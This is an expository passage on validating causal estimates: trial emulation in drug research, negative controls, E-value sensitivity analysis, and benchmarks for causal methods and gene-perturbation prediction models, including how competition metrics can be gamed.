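LaLonde had only a few facts about each person. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether far richer records would solve the problem. They used 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each and more than 5,000 features per user. For the observational estimates, they ignored the control group and compared users who saw the ad with users who were eligible to see it but didn't.

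Two methods adjusted for the differences between these users. Propensity score matching compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning predicts both each user's chance of seeing the ad and their outcome, then combines the two predictions, much like the doubly robust score. The table gives the median lift. Lift is the number of extra actions an ad caused, as a percentage of the number the same users would have taken without it.

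| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental one in 75 per cent of the cases where the experiment found a significant effect. With millions of users, even a small error can be statistically significant, so the medians are a better guide to the size of the error. An advertiser who relied on the better method would have thought that ads increased purchases nearly five times as much as they did.

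Facebook chooses which ad to show through an auction that takes into account how likely the user is to respond. Users who see an ad are therefore often those who would have bought the product anyway. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to missing details about each auction, which platforms don't usually store. More users and more flexible models can't make up for the missing data. The same team later predicted ad effects much more accurately with the model described earlier, which learned from past experiments.

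### Drug trials

In trial emulation, researchers write down the protocol of a trial and then follow it as closely as they can in existing records. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, what counts as an outcome and when follow-up starts. This prevents some mistakes unrelated to confounding. For example, if a study counts patients as treated only once they have collected a second prescription, those who die before then cannot enter the treated group, and the drug appears to prolong life.

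Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, report the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which used US insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. The researchers selected trials that looked feasible to emulate, registered each protocol before comparing outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. The trial and emulation results had a correlation of 0.82, and in two-thirds of cases the emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval.

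Adjustment often brought the emulation's estimate much closer to the trial's. In the LEADER trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio (the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it) was 0.87. The emulation gave 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after. Other emulations estimated an effect in the opposite direction from the trial's. In the IMPACT trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but the emulation gave 1.13.

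Half of the 32 emulations followed their trials closely, and for these the correlation was 0.93. For the other half it was 0.53. The team defined "closely" only after seeing the results, but Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined which departures from the trial mattered. Three stood out:

- **Starting treatment in hospital.** Insurance claims don't show which drugs patients receive during a hospital stay, so the emulation can miss the start of treatment.
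- **Stopping an earlier medicine.** Some trials made participants give up a medicine they were already taking. Part of the difference between the arms may then be due to stopping it, which ordinary patients rarely do.
- **Delayed effects.** If a drug takes a long time to work, many ordinary patients stop taking it before it can, while trial participants tend to continue.

In each case, the trial and the emulation answer somewhat different questions, so they could disagree even without confounding. Across 29 pairs of studies, these three departures accounted for almost all the disagreement beyond chance. However, Heyard and colleagues chose this set from 1,024 combinations of ten characteristics, and with only 29 pairs, some combination was likely to fit well by luck.

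A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution. It collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations, so closeness again seemed to matter. But the review's best combination of design features explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and stopping an earlier medicine made no detectable difference.

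Errors in opposite directions can also make the average look better than the individual estimates, so someone judging a single estimate needs to know the spread. In the 2026 review, the emulated effect divided by the trial's effect averaged 0.97, yet 31 per cent of the emulations fell outside the trial's confidence interval. An earlier study of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021), found a median ratio of 0.92 but "extreme" differences in 43 per cent of comparisons.

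The measure of agreement matters too. A common one counts an emulation as successful if its estimate does not differ significantly from the trial's, which makes success easier for imprecise emulations. In DAPA-CKD, a trial of a kidney treatment, the hazard ratio was 0.61. The emulation gave 0.80, which counts as agreement by this measure even though its interval, from 0.52 to 1.26, is consistent with both benefit and harm.

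### When analysts already know the answer

Almost every emulation in the 2026 review took place after the trial had published its result. An analyst who knows that result may keep adjusting reasonable choices, such as how long to follow patients and which diagnosis codes to count, until her estimate is close to it, perhaps without realizing it. If she has five defensible versions of an analysis, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of landing inside the trial's confidence interval by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. She may also never publish an emulation that fails to match the trial.

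Registering the protocol in advance limits this, but only 35 per cent of the studies in the review had a public protocol. Even a registered protocol may reflect what the analyst knows about the trial. When analysts use the same methods on a question that no trial has answered, they have no known result to guide their choices.

Observational studies that came before their corresponding trials provide a better test. In 16 such comparisons by Hemkens and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review, the observational studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. But they were not meant to emulate trials, so weaker designs may explain some of the difference.

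RCT-DUPLICATE aimed to predict the results of seven trials that were still running, according to the NIH Collaboratory's *Emulating Randomized Clinical Trials with Non-randomized Real-world Evidence Studies* (2023). Wang and Schneeweiss report on two of them. For CAROLINA, a trial of diabetes drugs, the predicted hazard ratio was 0.91 and the observed ratio was 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, the prediction was 1.35 and the result was 1.28. Both predictions were close, but neither trial found a significant difference between treatments, so predicting no difference every time would also have been consistent with both results.

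A more recent case involved a clear effect. In *Using real-world data to predict findings of an ongoing phase IV trial*, Kattinakere Sreedhara, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2025) registered a protocol for emulating SEPRA, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, before the trial's interim results came out. In 1,144 matched pairs of patients, those who started semaglutide were 1.30 times as likely to bring their blood sugar under control as those who started another drug. The interim results were consistent with this. These three successes are encouraging, but all come from one research group, which chose drug questions suited to its databases.

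### Looking for effects that cannot exist

A method's good record on other questions is only indirect evidence about the current one. If no trial has addressed the current question, the evaluator can still test the method by applying it to an effect that must be zero. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) connects this practice with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw.

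A **negative-control outcome** is one that the action can't affect but that a suspected confounder does. Suppose the pharmacist has adjusted her diary data for headache type and still finds that aspirin helps, but worries that the people who take it sleep better. Poor sleep makes colds more likely, but one aspirin can't prevent a cold three weeks later. If the people who took aspirin caught fewer colds three weeks later, they probably differed from the others in some way she hasn't adjusted for.

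An engineer can test a driving model in the same way, by having it predict how the car's braking would affect traffic on the far side of a solid barrier. If the model predicts that the traffic would slow down, it may have learned that drivers on both sides slow down in the rain.

If the check fails, something other than the action is producing a difference, but the pharmacist can't work out the size of the bias in headache recovery from the difference in colds. If the aspirin takers caught just as many colds as the others, and she has enough data to detect a difference, sleep becomes a less likely explanation. A confounder that affects headaches but not colds would still go undetected.

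An analyst can check a causal estimate by replacing the action with a **negative-control exposure**, which shares the action's confounders but should not affect the outcome. For example, researchers studying whether smoking during pregnancy lowers birth weight can also look at the partner's smoking, which is associated with similar incomes and diets but should affect the baby much less. If both appear equally harmful, shared circumstances probably explain much of the association. If only the mother's smoking is associated with birth weight, shared circumstances are a less likely explanation, but a difference between the parents, such as the mother's own diet, could still be responsible.

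**Placebo dates.** Coston describes a common test in policy research, in which analysts look for a law's effect before the law existed. If accidents were already falling faster in cities that later lowered their speed limits, the lower limits may not be the cause of the difference. People sometimes act on a law before it takes effect, though, so an early change isn't always a sign of bias. Passing the test doesn't rule out the effect of another change made at the same time, such as new speed cameras.

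Imbens and Xu ran a test of this kind on the job training data by estimating the program's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training started. The estimates from the trial were close to zero, as they should be, but every estimate from the surveys was large and negative. This was true even of the survey that had reproduced the trial's 1978 result, so that match may have been partly luck.

The 1978 estimates could still be unbiased despite the failed test. To run it, Imbens and Xu had to leave out 1975 earnings and employment, which the main analysis adjusts for. If the test failed only because those two variables were missing, the main estimate could be right. If the trainees also differed in something unrecorded, such as perseverance, it would be wrong. The test can't distinguish these two cases. A study of lottery winners had earnings for six years before the win, and its data passed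 the test. With several earlier years, an analyst can leave one out for testing and still adjust for the rest.

**An instrument's implications.** The pharmacist's calculation with randomly mailed free samples assumed that a sample affects recovery only through the tablet and never discourages anyone from taking one. If both assumptions hold, anyone who would take a tablet without a sample would also take one with a sample, and would have the same outcome either way. The share of customers who take a tablet and stay ill therefore can't be lower among those who received a sample, and she can check whether it is.

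Suppose the share is 12 per cent with a sample and 15 per cent without one. If chance can't explain the gap, at least one assumption is false. Perhaps the package contained a leaflet that advised people to rest, and resting cured some of them. The check probably wouldn't detect a leaflet that helped only a few people, because the samples also lead more people to take tablets, and some of those people stay ill, which raises the share. The check is most sensitive when the instrument barely changes what people do, but the estimate of the effect is then least precise.

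### Comparing with a trial that covers part of the population

Trials often exclude the people a prediction is about. Suppose a trial enrolled only adults under 65 and found that aspirin raised their recovery rate by 10 percentage points. An estimate from medical records gives an increase of 11 points for adults under 65 and 4 points for older people. The estimate for the younger group is close to the trial's result, which gives some reason to believe the estimate for the older group.

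Hussain and colleagues (2022) turn this reasoning into a procedure in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*. They start with several observational estimates, reject those that disagree with the trial on the groups it covered, and report an interval wide enough to include every remaining estimate for the groups it did not cover. The interval is reliable only if at least one of the original estimates is unbiased both inside and outside the trial's population.

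If the two studies disagree, they can't both be right about the same effect. Confounding may be the cause, or the studies may have used different doses or measured recovery differently. Agreement doesn't rule out confounding among people the trial left out. For example, doctors might avoid giving aspirin to older patients with other serious illnesses, which hardly any younger patients have. The estimate would then be accurate for people under 65 and wrong for everyone else.

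The comparison should also cover subgroups, because an estimate that is 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women can match the trial on average. *Detecting Critical Treatment Effect Bias in Small Subgroups* (De Bartolomeis et al., 2024) provides a test for subgroup differences that allows for those too small to matter in practice. *Hidden yet Quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis et al., 2024) uses a trial to calculate the minimum strength of unmeasured confounding in the records. The true strength could be greater, so a low minimum doesn't show that the confounding is weak. But if the minimum is enough to explain the whole estimated effect, the records provide no good evidence that the effect exists.

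### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Without a trial, an analyst can still calculate how much unmeasured confounding it would take to change a conclusion. This method, called sensitivity analysis, falls between assuming no unmeasured confounding and using no-assumption bounds, which allow for any amount of it.

One popular measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio, the probability of the outcome with the action divided by the probability without it. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

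E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the pharmacist's table of 1,000 diaries, 80 per cent of the people who took a tablet recovered, compared with 40 per cent of those who didn't, so the unadjusted risk ratio is 2. The E-value is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. This means a hidden confounder equally related to tablet-taking and recovery could explain away the whole association only if its risk ratio with each were at least 3.41.

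The figure of 3.41 comes from the most extreme case. Suppose the tablet does nothing, but some trait makes recovery 3.41 times as likely. Everyone who takes a tablet has the trait, and so do 29.3 per cent of the people who don't take one, so the trait is 3.41 times as common among the takers. If people without the trait recover at rate r, the takers recover at rate 3.41r. The others recover at an average rate of 0.293 × 3.41r + 0.707r = 1.71r. Dividing 3.41 by 1.71 gives 2, the ratio in the diaries.

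A confounder with a weaker relationship to either the treatment or the outcome would also be enough if its relationship to the other were stronger, for example with ratios of 2.5 and 6. Analysts usually report a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval for the risk ratio started at 1.2, that E-value would be only 1.69, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

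The main criticism, which Ioannidis, Tan and Blum made in 2019, is that the E-value contains no information about whether such a confounder exists, because it is calculated only from the risk ratio. A study that adjusted for a hundred characteristics and one that adjusted for none get the same E-value if they report the same ratio, although the second is far more likely to have missed an important confounder. People may still read a large E-value as a sign that the result is safe from confounding.

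The E-value of 3.41 from the diaries might have wrongly reassured the pharmacist if she had never recorded headache type. Mild headaches were four times as common among the people who took tablets, and they cleared between 2.25 and 2.67 times as often as migraines. This confounding is too weak to explain the whole association, but adjusting for headache type reduces the risk ratio from 2 to 1.18.

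The calculation is more useful if the analyst compares the required strength with the strength of confounders she has measured. After adjusting for headache type, the pharmacist could ask whether poor sleep might be even half as strongly related to tablet-taking and recovery as headache type is. To answer that, she needs information about sleep and headaches from outside her diaries.

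## Benchmarks with known interventional answers

Sensitivity analysis does not show whether an estimate is right. An evaluator can learn how often a method or a world model is right by testing it on problems with known answers. A benchmark provides data to learn from and an answer key that records what happens under each action. The key may be invented, worked out for a simple machine built for the purpose, or measured in thousands of real experiments.

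### Invented outcomes for real people

The best-known benchmark for estimating effects that differ between people uses data from the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a 1980s trial that offered childcare and home visits to premature babies with low birth weights. In 2011, the statistician Jennifer Hill made the data look observational by removing the treated children whose mothers were not white. This left 139 treated and 608 untreated children, with 25 recorded characteristics each. She then replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones, so she would know both potential outcomes for every child.

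In the version most later papers use, a child with characteristics x has an average outcome of exp((x + w) · β) without treatment and x · β − ω with it. The coefficients β are random, w adds 0.5 to each characteristic, and the constant ω makes the average effect on the treated children equal to 4. Because evaluators know both formulas, they can score a method on the effect for each child, which no real trial can measure.

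The 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) competition used real data on people's characteristics but simulated both treatments and outcomes. The organizers took 58 characteristics of 4,802 people from a study of pregnancy and childhood, defined 77 simulation settings, and generated 100 datasets from each. Methods that could model the outcome flexibly tended to do best.

In both benchmarks, the invented outcomes depend only on characteristics that the methods receive, so there is no unmeasured confounding. A good score shows that a method adjusts well for recorded confounders, but it is not evidence that a real hospital has recorded all of them.

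### When the ranking reflects the simulator

A simulator's equations influence which methods look good. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, a 2021 paper by Alicia Curth and colleagues, made this point about IHDP. To estimate an individual effect, you can model the outcomes with and without treatment and subtract, or you can model the effect directly. Modeling it directly should help when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. For example, blood pressure depends on many things, but a drug might lower it by an amount that depends only on age.

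In IHDP, the treatment effect is a linear function minus an exponential one. The effect is no simpler than the outcomes, so modeling it directly has little advantage. Methods that model the effect directly would do better on a simulator that added a simple effect to a complicated baseline. Neither simulator's equations come from the children's real outcomes, so a method's success on one of them is weak evidence that it suits real patients. The exponential also makes the effects much larger for some random draws of the coefficients β than for others, so a few extreme draws can dominate a method's average error.

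Simulated data can also reveal the answer by accident. Researchers often use simulated variables to test causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal diagram from data. Suppose A is random noise with variance 1, B is A plus independent noise with variance 1, and C is B plus further independent noise with variance 1. The variances of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order.

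Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald named this property varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, also from 2021, and found that it was common in standard simulations. They wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched several leading algorithms, whose performance dropped once the variables were rescaled to equal variance. In real data, the variances depend on the units. Recording C in kilometers instead of meters divides its variance by a million and moves it from last place to first.

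### Turning a trial into a confounded dataset

An evaluator can avoid inventing outcomes by selectively discarding participants from a randomized trial, a procedure that Amanda Gentzel, Purva Pruthi and David Jensen described in 2021. For each participant, the evaluator randomly draws a treatment, with probabilities that depend on a recorded characteristic, and keeps the participant only if the draw matches the treatment that the trial assigned.

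Suppose the pharmacist has run a trial of 1,000 customers, using a fair coin to assign treatment. Half the customers have mild headaches and half have migraines. In the pretend choices, people with mild headaches take a tablet 80 per cent of the time and people with migraines 20 per cent of the time.

| Trial participants | Number | Chance of staying in | Kept | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
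| Mild, tablet | 250 | 80% | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Mild, no tablet | 250 | 20% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Migraine, tablet | 250 | 20% | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Migraine, no tablet | 250 | 80% | 200 | 60 (30%) |

The 500 people the pharmacist keeps show the same confounding as her earlier diaries, with an apparent effect of 40 points instead of the full trial's 10. She can check whether a method recovers the 10-point effect from the confounded data. She can also delete the column for headache type and check whether the method reports that the effect is no longer identifiable.

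The fair coin gives everyone a one-half chance of staying in, whatever their headache, so the mix of headaches doesn't change. If the trial had given tablets to two-thirds of participants, people with mild headaches would have a 60 per cent chance of staying in and people with migraines a 40 per cent chance. The average effect in the remaining sample could then differ from the trial's, and the pharmacist would have to reweight the sample.

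The outcomes are real, which is the main advantage over IHDP. But the evaluator still creates the confounding, and real doctors may choose treatments for reasons that are harder to adjust for. The reference answer is also an estimate with sampling noise, and it covers only average effects. Gentzel and her colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets from trials, simulators and other sources. Performance differed notably between the sources, so a method that does well on simulated data may not do well on real outcomes.

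### Machines with known causes

Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices, the Causal Chambers, to produce real measurements from physics that they understand. One is a wind tunnel, in which a computer sets the power of two fans and the opening of a hatch while sensors record quantities such as fan speed and air pressure. The other is a tunnel with a colored light source at one end, two rotating polarizers in the middle, and light sensors and a camera. Because the computer can set any control at random, they could check their causal diagram of each device by experiment.

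The physics also determines the size of some effects. The share of polarized light that passes through the second polarizer is roughly the squared cosine of the angle between the two, so increasing that angle from 0 to 60 degrees should cut the transmitted light to a quarter of its original level. A world model trained on footage of the tunnel should be able to predict this drop, and anyone can check the prediction by turning the polarizer.

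In 2025, Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge used an optical experiment of this kind to test causal representation learning methods, which try to recover underlying causes, such as the light's color and the polarizers' angles, from raw data such as images. They designed the experiment to satisfy the methods' core assumptions and chose methods that represent different approaches. All the methods failed to recover the causes, and most still failed when the team replaced the real images with a simple simulation. Real systems are rarely as simple as a lamp and two filters, so a model trained on video may also fail to discover the right variables by itself.

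Success in a chamber would show that a method can handle real sensors and noise. But the chambers have few variables, and no driver or doctor chooses the settings for unrecorded reasons, so a method that does well there could still fail on hospital records.

### Thousands of real interventions on genes

Cell biologists can test far more interventions than hospitals can. In Perturb-seq, they use viruses to deliver short pieces of RNA, called guides, into a large pool of cells. Each guide directs molecular machinery to one gene, either to repress it (CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi) or to boost its activity (CRISPR activation). They keep the dose of virus low so that most infected cells receive a single guide, and chance largely determines which one. Sequencing the RNA in each cell then identifies the guide and measures the activity of thousands of genes, which together form the cell's expression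 profile. Cells with guides that target no gene serve as controls.

The cells with a given guide are like one arm of a trial. Their average profile estimates the result of do(repress this gene), and subtracting the controls' average gives the effect. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without the guide.

Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, tested their model, GEARS, on two such screens, with 1,543 perturbations in one human cell line (RPE1) and 1,092 in another (K562). They used the held-out-perturbation task, which has since become standard. The evaluator removes all cells with certain guides, trains the model on the rest, and has it predict the average profile of the removed cells. Because the training data don't include the intervention, the model must use other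 information about the target gene, such as the database of gene functions that GEARS uses.

The simplest baseline predicts that nothing changes. A much stronger baseline averages the profiles of all perturbations in the training data and predicts that average for every held-out gene, so it uses no information about which gene was targeted.

Predicting from averages works because many perturbations have similar effects. For instance, repressing any of many essential genes may slow a cell's growth, and the same growth-related genes then respond. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2026) calls these shared effects systematic variation. It found that baselines built from averages performed about as well as three established models, including GEARS, on ten datasets.

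### Do deep networks beat the average?

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep learning models with simple baselines. Five of the seven were foundation models, which are trained on data from very large collections of cells before being adapted to a particular task.

The first test used data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes, all activated in K562 cells. The models trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline uses no data on pairs. It predicts y_A + y_B − y_0, where y_A and y_B are the average profiles after activating each gene alone and y_0 is the control profile. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

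The additive baseline can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects wouldn't suggest. Predicting these would be a good reason to use a more complex model. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models was better at finding them than the baseline that predicts no change from control. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction for every perturbation. This is perhaps the paper's most damaging finding, because it doesn't depend on how one measures error.

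In the second test, on perturbations of single genes that were absent from the models' training data, no model consistently predicted better than the average response or a simple linear model. The linear model represents each measured gene and each perturbation by a short list of numbers, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took from different sources. Numbers from models trained on atlases of undisturbed cells improved predictions only slightly over random numbers. With numbers from perturbations of another cell line, the linear model consistently predicted better than every other model. The causal hierarchy would lead us to expect this, since the atlases are observational data and the perturbations are experiments.

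The benchmark used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and did not exclude perturbations that might have failed to affect their target. But other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep models.

### The dispute over metrics

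Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, replied that the metrics were mostly at fault. Several of them had already argued, in *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), that common metrics reward a model for making the same prediction every time.

One such metric is the correlation between predicted and observed changes from control. Suppose a perturbation's effect is a shared response m plus a specific part s, unrelated to m, and the squared changes add up to 9 for m and 1 for s. A model that always predicts m then has a correlation of about 3/√10 = 0.95 with the true effect, although its predictions don't distinguish between perturbations. Subtracting the average response before computing the correlation removes this advantage.

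Squared error has a different problem, which Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, work out. Let V be the noise in a measured profile, again as a sum of squares over genes. The average response misses the specific part, so its expected squared error is |s|² + V. A repeat of the experiment captures the specific part but adds noise of its own, so its error is 2V. With |s|² = 1 and V = 4, the errors are:

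| Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Average response | 5 |
| An actual repeat of the experiment | 8 |
| 80% average response, 20% repeat | 4.8 |
| The true effect, without noise | 4 |

By this metric, the average response scores better than a repeat of the real experiment, and even a perfect model would improve on the average by only a fifth. In K562 data, Huang and colleagues found that blending the average response with 20 per cent of the repeat gave the lowest error of the blends they tried. Measuring more cells would reduce V and make the metric more useful.

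Miller and colleagues therefore test every metric on two controls. The negative control is an uninformative prediction, such as the average response, and the positive control comes from repeated measurements of the same perturbation. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates the two. Many of the better metrics weight each gene by the size of its measured response, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. Weighting helps because, if only 50 of 5,000 genes respond, 99 per cent of the terms in an unweighted error come from genes with no response to predict.

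Miller and colleagues report that deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines on well-calibrated metrics across 14 datasets. In some cases, the models also beat the additive baseline on combinations of genes.

The reply establishes that a tie on squared error is weak evidence against a model. But weighting can create two problems. If nearly all the weight falls on the genes that responded, a model can wrongly predict large changes in the others with little effect on its score. If the weights are computed from the same cells as the answer, genes whose measured response was large partly by chance get too much weight. An evaluator can avoid the second problem by choosing the weights from one experiment and scoring on another.

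Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, list strengths and weaknesses for each metric without naming a best one. For example, correlation relative to the average response is robust to shared effects, but it is harder to interpret, and it isn't clear what baseline to compare it with. They also suggest predicting things that biologists care about directly, such as how fast cells multiply.

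### Good scores, wrong genes

Later benchmarks test more specific predictions than whether a profile is close overall. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and three baselines on data from seven studies. In one test, the predictions of all nine had correlations above 0.9 with the observed changes in cells from new donors. Yet only about 35 per cent of the 50 genes that each model predicted would change most were among the 50 that did.

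They also made the held-out cases harder by selecting genes whose proteins were less similar to any in training, since a random choice usually leaves some close relatives in the training data. The average squared error fell by about 10 per cent, an apparent improvement, but the overlap among the top 50 genes fell by 23 per cent.

For new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81 per cent of the genes that responded, but their predicted changes were less than 30 per cent of the actual size. A linear baseline got the overall size about right, but the direction right only 49 per cent of the time. Correct directions might be enough for choosing which drug to test next, but choosing a dose also requires accurate sizes.

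Adding more interventional data sometimes made predictions worse. When the target was a large K562 screen, adding one earlier K562 dataset to the training data improved all six reported metrics on average, but adding another from the same study made all six worse.

*AmbiModBench* reports every score as a gain over the average response, which Huang and colleagues recompute for each split of the data. Their main metric is the percentage of the 100 genes with the strongest measured response for which the model predicts the correct direction of change. On RPE1 cells, kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple method, gained 2.31 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 3.18). It did no better than the average response on K562 cells, and the result on a third dataset was inconclusive.

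The RPE1 gain grew from 0.01 points with a tenth of the training perturbations to 2.38 with all of them, though the second figure comes from five of the six splits. So the method seems to learn something specific about genes that nobody has perturbed, but not much. The one neural network in the comparison showed no detectable gain, but Huang and colleagues tried only one configuration of it, and it wasn't one of the published foundation models.

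They also tested the metrics by shuffling the gene labels on a real measured response, which assigned the right amounts of change to the wrong genes. Correlation, squared error and the overlap of top genes all detected the shuffle. Two measures that compare only the overall spread of values did not change, so a model could get a perfect score on them while being wrong about every gene.

### The Virtual Cell Challenges

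The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, started an annual competition to settle such questions on data that no entrant had seen. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the first one. The organizers repressed 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, measured about 1,000 cells for each, and withheld some of the results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. There were three metrics:

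- The differential expression score measured whether a model identified the right set of responding genes.
- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether each prediction was closer to its own result than to the results of other perturbations.
- Mean absolute error measured the average error across all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error. The scoring rule did not penalize scores below the baseline, so teams could ignore this metric. That exposed a weakness in the discrimination score, which added up the absolute differences over genes. Consider a model that predicts the right pattern for two genes, while the true changes are (3, 3) and another perturbation's are (0, −1):

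| Prediction | Distance to its own result | Distance to the other result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2 |
| (5, 5) | 4 | 11 |
| (500, 500) | 994 | 1,001 |

The cautious prediction in the first row is closer to the wrong result than to the right one. Multiplying it by ten reverses this, and so does multiplying it by a thousand, although the prediction is then absurd. Once predictions are large enough, only their signs affect which result is closest. Mean absolute error would normally have penalized the exaggeration, but here it carried no penalty. The third-placed team scaled its predictions to improve the discrimination score and published an analysis of the effect.

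The score for responding genes was also flawed. It relies on a statistical test that compares individual cells, but many models predict only one average profile. Teams, including the winners, therefore submitted many copies of that profile. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* that this common practice can make tiny predicted changes look statistically significant, because the test counts every copy as an independent cell. In their data, 67.1 per cent of perturbation-gene pairs passed the threshold. After accounting for this, they compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, a standard method from before the deep learning era, which took gene functions as input.

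Arc Institute concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", though it saw real progress in telling perturbations apart and finding the genes that respond. The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes an entry, based on a model from 1970, that led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th. The organizers added a prize for the best average rank over seven metrics, and a team from Altos Labs won it with a deep generative model. This win is some evidence for deep networks, since seven metrics are harder to game at once than two.

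The 2026 competition, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), set a harder task. Entrants received profiles of undisturbed cells from six cell lines and a list of genes to repress, but no perturbation data from those lines. They could train on any other data. This is the transportability problem from the section on trials, with cell lines in place of groups of patients. The organizers reserved three of the six lines for the final test and ranked teams on six metrics.

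Illumina, which sells sequencing equipment, announced that it had won, ahead of about 1,500 competitors. It credited its own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines and a new algorithm, which it released in an open-source version. The announcement gives no scores or comparison with a trivial baseline, so we can't tell from it whether the entry predicts effects well enough to replace any experiments.

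Using more metrics may not protect a benchmark for long, because developers can train models to improve those metrics directly. *CellRFT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the kind of metrics that the competition uses. One model improved on all 13 reported metrics, although training on one metric could make others worse. Once developers optimize a set of metrics, evaluators should use a measurement outside that set to check whether the models predict the biology better.

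### How repeatable the answer key is

A model can't predict the noise in an experiment, so evaluators compare its score with how well repeats of the experiment agree. Repeats agree very poorly in some of the datasets in *Chem-PerturBridge* (2026), which collects measurements of how cells respond to drugs. In one dataset, with more than 11,000 compounds, repeats for the same compound had an average rank correlation of 0.098, compared with 0.140 for a baseline based on the average profile. In another, sci-Plex, repeats of the same drug agreed no better than profiles of different drugs did.

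A perfect model would correlate better with a noisy measurement than a repeat of that measurement would, because the repeat adds noise of its own. If two independent repeats have a correlation of r, the true effect has a correlation of about √r with either one. With r = 0.10, a perfect model would score about 0.32.

Few screens include true repeats, so evaluators usually split the cells with a given guide into two random halves. Huang (2026), in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*, a single-author preprint independent of *AmbiModBench*, shows that the halves can agree even when the guide does nothing. After the virus delivers the guides, the cells divide for days or weeks, and all the cells with one guide may descend from a few ancestors. Each family of descendants, or clone, has its own peculiarities, which appear in both halves because both contain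 the same clones.

Huang checked this on guides that target genes inactive in human T cells. These guides should have no effect, so the measured changes in the two halves should point the same way about half the time. When the halves were random, the changes pointed the same way for 96 to 100 per cent of targets. When each half used a different guide for the same gene, and therefore different clones, this fell to 48 to 55 per cent.

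Measuring more cells did not help, because it reduces random noise but does not remove the clones. For one donor, the correlation between random halves of the cells rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells grew, even though these inactive perturbations have no effect to predict. Benchmarks then apply the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the agreement for the full set of cells, which here gives 0.39.

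Shared clones can also inflate models' scores. In the T-cell screen, published models that transfer effects from one cell state to another scored well even on inactive perturbations when the input and the answer came from descendants of the same infected cells. For the model STATE, the gain disappeared when the answer came from separately infected cells. The problem appears to be much smaller in the cell lines that most benchmarks use.

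### Where the evidence stands, and a checklist

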